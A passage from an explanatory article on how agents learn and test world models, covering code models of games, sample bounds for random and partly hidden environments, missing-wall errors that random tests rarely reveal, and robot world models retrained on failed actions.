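The verified version scored highest in every row, but in two rows it led the simplified version by less than two points. It cost 1.8 to 3.3 times as much as the textual version. Simplifying the plain executable version raised the score by 3 to 8 points in three rows but lowered it by about 3 points in the weakest setting, where the agent may not yet have had a sound program to simplify.

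Requiring the agent to maintain a complete model of the game as a program did not reliably help by itself, and with GPT-5.5 the textual version did better than the executable one at both settings. The textual agent had no such requirement but could still run Python and write short programs at any time, so this result doesn't show that code was useless.

Choosing a stronger model or more reasoning often made a larger difference than changing the version. Rodionov then tested updated textual and verified versions with GPT-5.6 Sol. At extra-high effort, the verified version completed all 183 levels and scored 98.97, while the textual version missed five levels and scored 92.34. At maximum effort, both completed every level:

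| Version | Score | Actions | Cost (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual | 95.97 | 10,111 | 30.60 |
| Verified | 98.77 | 7,758 | 103.49 |

The human baseline was 17,135 actions. With this model, the agent could therefore finish the public games without a complete program or an exact check against the record. The verified version still took about 2,350 fewer actions, but it used more than three times as many tokens.

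The scores don't show how much of the benefit came from replaying the record, because the verified agent also received templates and other tools. Each agent played each game only once in each setting, and individual results varied widely. On one game, the verified version scored 4.76 with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort but between 47.62 and 100 in the other three settings of the main study. Rodionov hid the names of the games and blocked web searches, but GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games were public and may have seen them in training. Their results on unfamiliar games could be lower.

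## What changes when the world is random, partly hidden or continuous?

In the corridor, each action always has the same result, the agent sees the whole state, and there are only ten states. Few real environments are this simple. If results depend on chance, a surprising observation doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong. If players can't see part of the state, a model can predict every transition correctly and still be wrong about what the players know. And if positions and speeds vary continuously, infinitely many models can fit the record, so the search may never stop finding counterexamples.

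### When a surprise counts as evidence

Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, so "right" sometimes leaves the agent where it is, and the agent's model puts the probability of a slip at 10%. One slip doesn't contradict this model, and neither do two in a row. Only an outcome the model gives zero probability, such as a step to the left, refutes it immediately.

A deterministic program predicts one outcome for each state and action, and gives every other outcome probability zero. Once the action "right" in cell 3 has both worked and slipped, no deterministic program can fit all the observed data. WorldCoder's data-consistency constraint would then fail after every action, and no rewrite of the program could satisfy it.

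The agent can instead compare its model, which has a slip rate of 10%, with a rival whose rate is, say, 30%. After each step, it divides the probability of all the observations so far under the rival by their probability under its own model. A slip multiplies this ratio by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and a normal step multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the 10% model is true, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however often the agent checks. In general, an agent that rejects its model when the ratio reaches 1/δ rejects a true model with probability at most δ. If the real slip rate is 30%, the ratio reaches 20 after a little over 20 steps on average. An ordinary counterexample is the extreme case in which the current model gives an observation zero probability, so the ratio becomes infinite in one step.

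Bad luck can therefore eliminate the true model, and the limits on refinements rest on the assumption that this never happens. Comparing the model with 100 rivals at the same total risk requires waiting until the ratio reaches 2,000 before rejecting it.

When a model can include chance, a learner can also miss a rule by treating its effects as random. "The exit opens half the time" is compatible with any record of the exit, because it allows both results. But if the exit always opens with the key and never without it, the correct rule gives each observed result probability 1, and the vague one gives it 1/2. After five tries, the full record is 32 times as probable under the correct rule as under the vague one.

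### How many visits does a pair need?

To estimate a slip rate without any candidates in mind, the agent can try an action m times and use the observed frequency. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the probability that this frequency is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2mε²). To get within ε with confidence 1 − δ, it is therefore enough to make

m ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

visits. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 185 visits. For ε = 0.01 it is 18,445, because ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times the data.

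To get all 30 pairs right at once, an agent has to divide δ among them. With ε = 0.1, each pair then needs 355 visits, or 10,650 in total, compared with 30 in the deterministic corridor. The optimistic algorithm R-MAX likewise waits for m visits to a pair before using the observed frequencies. Until then, it predicts the highest reward for that pair. The model still changes at most |S| × |A| times, but those changes may take |S| × |A| × m observations.

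Even 10,650 observations may be too few to plan with. An error of 0.1 in the slip rate makes ε_T, the distance in the simulation lemma, equal to 0.2. With γ = 0.9, the lemma guarantees only that the error in a policy's value is at most 9, when the highest possible value is 10. To lower that bound to 0.45, the agent would need to know the slip rates to within 0.005, which takes about 142,000 visits per pair and 4.3 million in all.

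A narrower candidate class helps here as much as it did in the deterministic case. If the learner assumes that every cell is equally slippery, 185 moves anywhere in the corridor are enough to estimate the slip probability to within 0.1.

### Programs that predict probabilities

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents OneLife, a system that gives each candidate rule a weight. They tested it in a survival game where the player gathers wood, makes tools and fights zombies that move partly at random. A language model explores the game for a single episode, without goals or rewards. For each change in the recorded states, a language model then writes a small rule, called a law. Each law has a condition for when it applies and gives probabilities for one part of the next state, such as a zombie's position.

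Several laws may apply to the same quantity. OneLife combines them by multiplication, so the probability of a value v is proportional to

φ₁(v)^θ₁ × φ₂(v)^θ₂ × …,

where φᵢ(v) is the probability that law i gives to v, and θᵢ is the law's weight. Suppose the only law that applies to a zombie gives it an 80% chance of stepping toward the player and a 20% chance of stepping away. With weight 1, the model predicts exactly that. With weight 0.5 it predicts 67% and 33%, and with weight 0 it predicts 50% for each, as if the law didn't exist.

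OneLife chooses the weights that make the recorded transitions most probable, which pushes the weights of bad laws toward zero. If a law gave zero probability to something that happened, its weight must be 0, because any positive weight would give the whole record zero probability, so one observation can still refute a law that allows no exceptions.

In the main test, each model had to pick out the real next state from a list that also contained 6 to 10 states that break the game's rules. OneLife ranked the real state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 13.0% when Khan and colleagues didn't fit the weights. WorldCoder, which assumes a deterministic world, scored 0.0%, below the 8.5% of a model that scored states at random. OneLife's result is also low, since it usually ranked an impossible state above the real one. In three planning tasks, its simulations favored the better of two plans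 each time, for example making a sword before fighting the zombies, although guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

Predicting each random quantity well is not enough for planning if the quantities depend on one another. Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *CASSANDRA*, used code for the predictable part of a business simulation and a Bayesian network for the random part. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which quantities influence which, with a probability model for each. In a simulated coffee shop, they compared four versions with about the same prediction error:

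| How the model treats random quantities | Average budget after 50 days |
|---|---|
| Network based on a language model's suggestions and data | 9,951 |
| Each quantity predicted separately | 4,853 |
| Network found from a random start, without the language model | 1,670 |
| Chain in random order | 988 |

For example, the version with separate predictions missed that satisfied customers bring in more customers on the same day, and it sometimes went bankrupt. Wrong connections did more harm than having no connections. All four planners had the exact rules for everything except the random part, so the comparison isolates that part. The user has to specify which quantities are random, and Lymperopoulos and colleagues leave inferring this from data to future work.

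### What can a player know?

In a card game, players see only part of the state, so a code world model needs two more functions. An observation function returns what a player sees in each state. An inference function, like the belief function in Beacon, lists the states compatible with everything the player has seen. A record of full states and actions doesn't test either function.

When part of the world is hidden, a model can predict transitions perfectly and still be wrong about what players observe. Aguilar Martín demonstrated this with a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the center cell, even after someone has played there. GPT-5.4 wrote one program from the full rules and another from rules that mentioned hidden information without identifying the hidden cell. Both programs had a transition accuracy of 1.000. The first also got every observation and inference right,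 but the second got 2% of observations and 18% of inferences right.

The second program could have done better only by luck, because the missing rule was arbitrary and appeared in neither the instructions nor the transitions. Records of what the players saw would have exposed the mistake almost immediately. An agent in an unknown environment has only records of this kind, made from its own observations. It never sees the full state, so it can't check the predicted transitions directly.

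A wrong inference function can be disastrous, as in Beacon, where it lost every game. Aguilar Martín also works out how many random games it takes to check an inference function everywhere. An information state is a set of situations that a player can't tell apart. Suppose players have at most b actions to choose from, every information state can come up after at most d decisions, and the rarest relevant deal of the cards has probability p. A random game then reaches any given information state with probability at least p/b^d. If there are I information states, the probability that N games miss at least one of them is at most

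I × e^(−Np/b^d).

Playing (b^d/p) × ln(I/δ) games is enough to keep this below δ. For Leduc poker, with b = 3, d = 6, p = 1/120 and 576 information states, that is about 818,000 games at δ = 0.05. Using the exact probability of the rarest information state lowers the number to about 27,000, still far more than the 8,000 games in the experiment. For Kuhn poker, a smaller game with three cards and 12 information states, 66 games are enough, and the experiment used 80.

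The gap in Leduc probably matters little. Under a strategy close to the game-theoretic optimum, only 0.013% of decisions would fall in information states that 8,000 random games miss. When Aguilar Martín deepened the game by allowing more raises, the share for tree-search players was zero with up to four raises per round and 1.3% with up to six. Good players tend to avoid the aggressive play that produces long betting sequences, whereas good players of Beacon always reach the final round.

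The bound also assumes that the test compares the inferred states with the true set at every visit, and this comparison again requires the real rules of the game.

### When the loop need not end

Suppose the exit has a lever that moves any distance from 0 to 1, and the exit opens if the agent pushes the lever at least as far as an unknown threshold. The learner always guesses that the threshold is in the middle of the range that is still possible, and the planner pushes exactly that far. If the real threshold is 1, the agent pushes to 1/2, then 3/4, then 7/8, and so on. Every push fails, every new model fits the record, and the loop never ends. The halving argument for finite classes doesn't apply, because half of an infinite set is still infinite.

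A learner that accepts some imprecision can stop. After ten failures, the threshold must lie within 0.001 of the end of the range, so the agent can push the lever all the way.

Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, make a more general search stop in the same way. They look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose constant decrease proves that a system will settle down. Each candidate is a list of numbers. A counterexample rules out the current candidate and every other candidate on its side of a flat boundary. The learner then proposes a point near the center of the remaining region, and the search ends when that region can't contain a ball of radius γ. For lists of three numbers between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.1, their formula allows about 8,800 candidates. The method requires the acceptable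 candidates to form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable candidates is also acceptable. Programs rarely have this property, since there is no sensible mixture of "the exit needs the key" and "the exit always opens".

They can also prove things about states where they took no measurements, because they assume a known Lipschitz constant L, meaning that the system's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. One measurement then limits what the system can do nearby. For systems with two or three variables, a few thousand measurements were enough, in the best case less than 0.01% of what an earlier method with evenly spaced measurements needed. But the guarantee holds only if L is correct, and measurements alone can't establish that, because there could be a wall where nobody has measured, which would make the assumed L wrong.

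### Smooth errors spread out, but walls don't

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* uses Lipschitz constants to show which errors can hide from a test. Let the real transition function and the model both have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, and suppose that they differ by η at one point. For any tolerance ε below η, they then differ by more than ε at every possible input within a distance of

(η − ε)/(2L)

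of that point. Each function can change by at most L per unit of distance, so the difference between them can shrink by at most 2L per unit. At distance ρ it is still at least η − 2Lρ, which is above ε as long as ρ is below the stated radius.

For example, with η = 4.2, ε = 0.01 and L = 5, the radius is about 0.42. A large error can only occupy a small region if L is large. The cart on its track has two state variables and one action, so shrinking an error region to a thousandth of its volume, without making the error smaller, requires an L ten times as large.

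If a cart's next step would end just short of a wall, the cart keeps its speed, but if the step would end just past the wall, its speed drops to 0. The two starting states can be arbitrarily close, so no finite L holds for the real transition function. A program that leaves out the wall can still be exactly right everywhere else.

For comparison, the cart experiments also tested a smooth error, a patch of extra drag in place of the wall. With either one at position 4, 18% of random runs revealed that the model lacked the patch and 14% revealed that it lacked the wall, so 40 runs would almost always expose either error. The patch was harmless to a planner that didn't know about it. When the patch was twice as strong, that planner did better than one with the true model, which often gave up on the larger reward because of the slowdown.

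Changing the tolerance ε doesn't help find a missing wall. The share of random runs that revealed the wall stayed the same as ε varied from 10^−9 to 0.3.

### What the missing wall costs

In the planning experiment, the cart can earn a small reward on the left or a much larger one on the right, but the wall blocks the larger one. The planner samples sequences of actions, simulates each with its model, takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again. With the true model, the cart goes left. With the model that leaves out the wall, the cart drives right, hits the wall and keeps pushing until the episode ends. This happened in every episode, wherever the wall was.

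| Wall position | Random runs that hit the wall | Chance that 40 runs all miss it | Return with the true model | Return without the wall rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.003 | 17.77 | 0.00002 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 0.17 | 17.77 | 0.0004 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 0.63 | 17.77 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.91 | 17.77 | 0.94 |

In a larger run of 100 episodes with the wall at 8, leaving out the rule lowered the return by 17.72 points on average, which was essentially all of it. In the army game, leaving out the tiebreak lowered the score by only 0.091 out of a possible 1. The designers of the cart world put the large reward behind the wall, so the cart result shows how harmful a missing rule can be but doesn't estimate the typical harm.

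The loss also depends on the planner. With the cross-entropy method (CEM), which repeatedly samples new plans close to the best ones so far, the same faulty model caused almost no loss. In the settings tested, CEM's simulated plans crossed the wall less often, so the search rarely used the wrong predictions. A search that doesn't look as far can also miss real rewards.

Each collision is a counterexample to the model, but the planner keeps pushing because nothing in the experiment uses the collision to correct the model. In a further test, the planner marked the place where a prediction had failed and cut off any simulated path that crossed it. After one collision, the cart avoided the wall, although the model was still wrong. The same method worked less well around a disc-shaped obstacle in two dimensions, failing in 7 of 20 episodes in the hardest setting.

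### Plans that exploit a latent model

Neural world models usually have no single missing rule to find. Tian and colleagues found that more search can make a plan worse, and they propose measuring how often this happens. They run the planner once and, after every round of search, carry out its current plan in the simulator. They then count how many of the problems solved in at least one round the final plan fails. They tried this on three published world models with CEM and with MPPI, a similar planner that averages its sampled plans, giving more weight to those with a low predicted cost.

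| World model | Task | Solved problems lost with CEM | Solved problems lost with MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | 52% | 68% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | 0% | not tested |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | 0% | not tested |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | 14% | 32% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | 6% | not tested |
| LeWM | Reacher | 47% | not tested |
| LeWM | Cube | 16% | 17% |
| LeWM | PushT | 8% | not tested |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | 7% | 7% |

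The rates vary so much that you can't infer much about one task from a result on another, even with the same model. Bad plans are also hard to identify from the model's own predictions. On Wall, where the agent has to go through a door between two rooms, the predicted cost was hardly better than guessing at separating failing plans from working ones. The best of several measures of how unusual a predicted future looked was only slightly better.

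Tian and colleagues therefore added a check that compares a plan with its predicted future. These models predict one state for every five actions. A small separate network estimates the sum of those five actions from two successive predicted states. If the estimate differs from the planned sum, the planner penalizes the plan. With this check, CEM's final plan succeeded on 76% of the Wall problems instead of 39%. MPPI with JEPA-WM improved from 56% to 94%. The check did not significantly help planners that had lost few problems, and on PushT with JEPA-WM success fell from 67% to 52%.

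The Wall failures came from an error in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions change by only one. The model fitted these incorrect positions normally and so learned to underestimate how far an action moves the agent. After the model was trained on corrected positions, CEM succeeded on 82% of the problems without the check.

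### Robot models that expect success

The check makes a planner avoid bad predictions but doesn't improve the model. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) retrained robot world models on actions that had failed. The published models they tested often predicted that such actions would succeed. Robots mostly learn from successful demonstrations, which may not be enough. If the data contain only one action for each situation, a predictor that ignores the action can fit them as well as one that uses it.

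The CureWM method starts from a successful demonstration and changes the actions from some point on, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object early. The robot carries out the altered actions, and the model trains on the real outcomes, including those that still succeed. The training data then includes different actions that lead to different results from the same starting point.

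On 484 simulated failures kept out of the CureWM training data, a model with extra training on the original data predicted success 80% of the time. Four CureWM models did so between 30% and 43% of the time. When a real robot arm had to pick up a cup and put it down, predictions of a success-like future fell from 27 of 30 failures to 10 of 30. Most of the simulated failures were variations of demonstrations already in the original data, so they are a weaker test of new situations than one might expect from 484 cases.

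A model could get such results just by predicting failure more often for every action. In simulation, the share of successful actions that the model wrongly rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%, but the model also became better at telling successes from failures. Given one of each at random, it rated the success higher 74% of the time, up from about half. On one set of longer tasks, whose training data included no altered demonstrations, it still did no better than chance.

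The model also learned more from the altered demonstrations than from ordinary failures. Xu and colleagues compared 140 altered demonstrations with 140 failures from the robot's own attempts. The average difference between the model's ratings of successful and failed actions was 0.124 after training on the altered demonstrations and 0.014 after training on the robot's own failures. The shared starting points may explain this, but the two sets also contained different kinds of failure.

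Better predictions did not make the robots more successful. In the main simulation, the average success rate was 96.6% with CureWM and 96.8% with the same amount of extra training on the original data. In a simulated kitchen, one version trained on failed grasps opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, compared with 28 for the original model. The network that makes the predictions there also generates the robot's actions, so it may have learned to imitate some of the failures. When the experimenters stopped training it to reproduce the failed actions, it opened the drawer in 20 of 30 attempts and closed a double door in all 30, up from 23.
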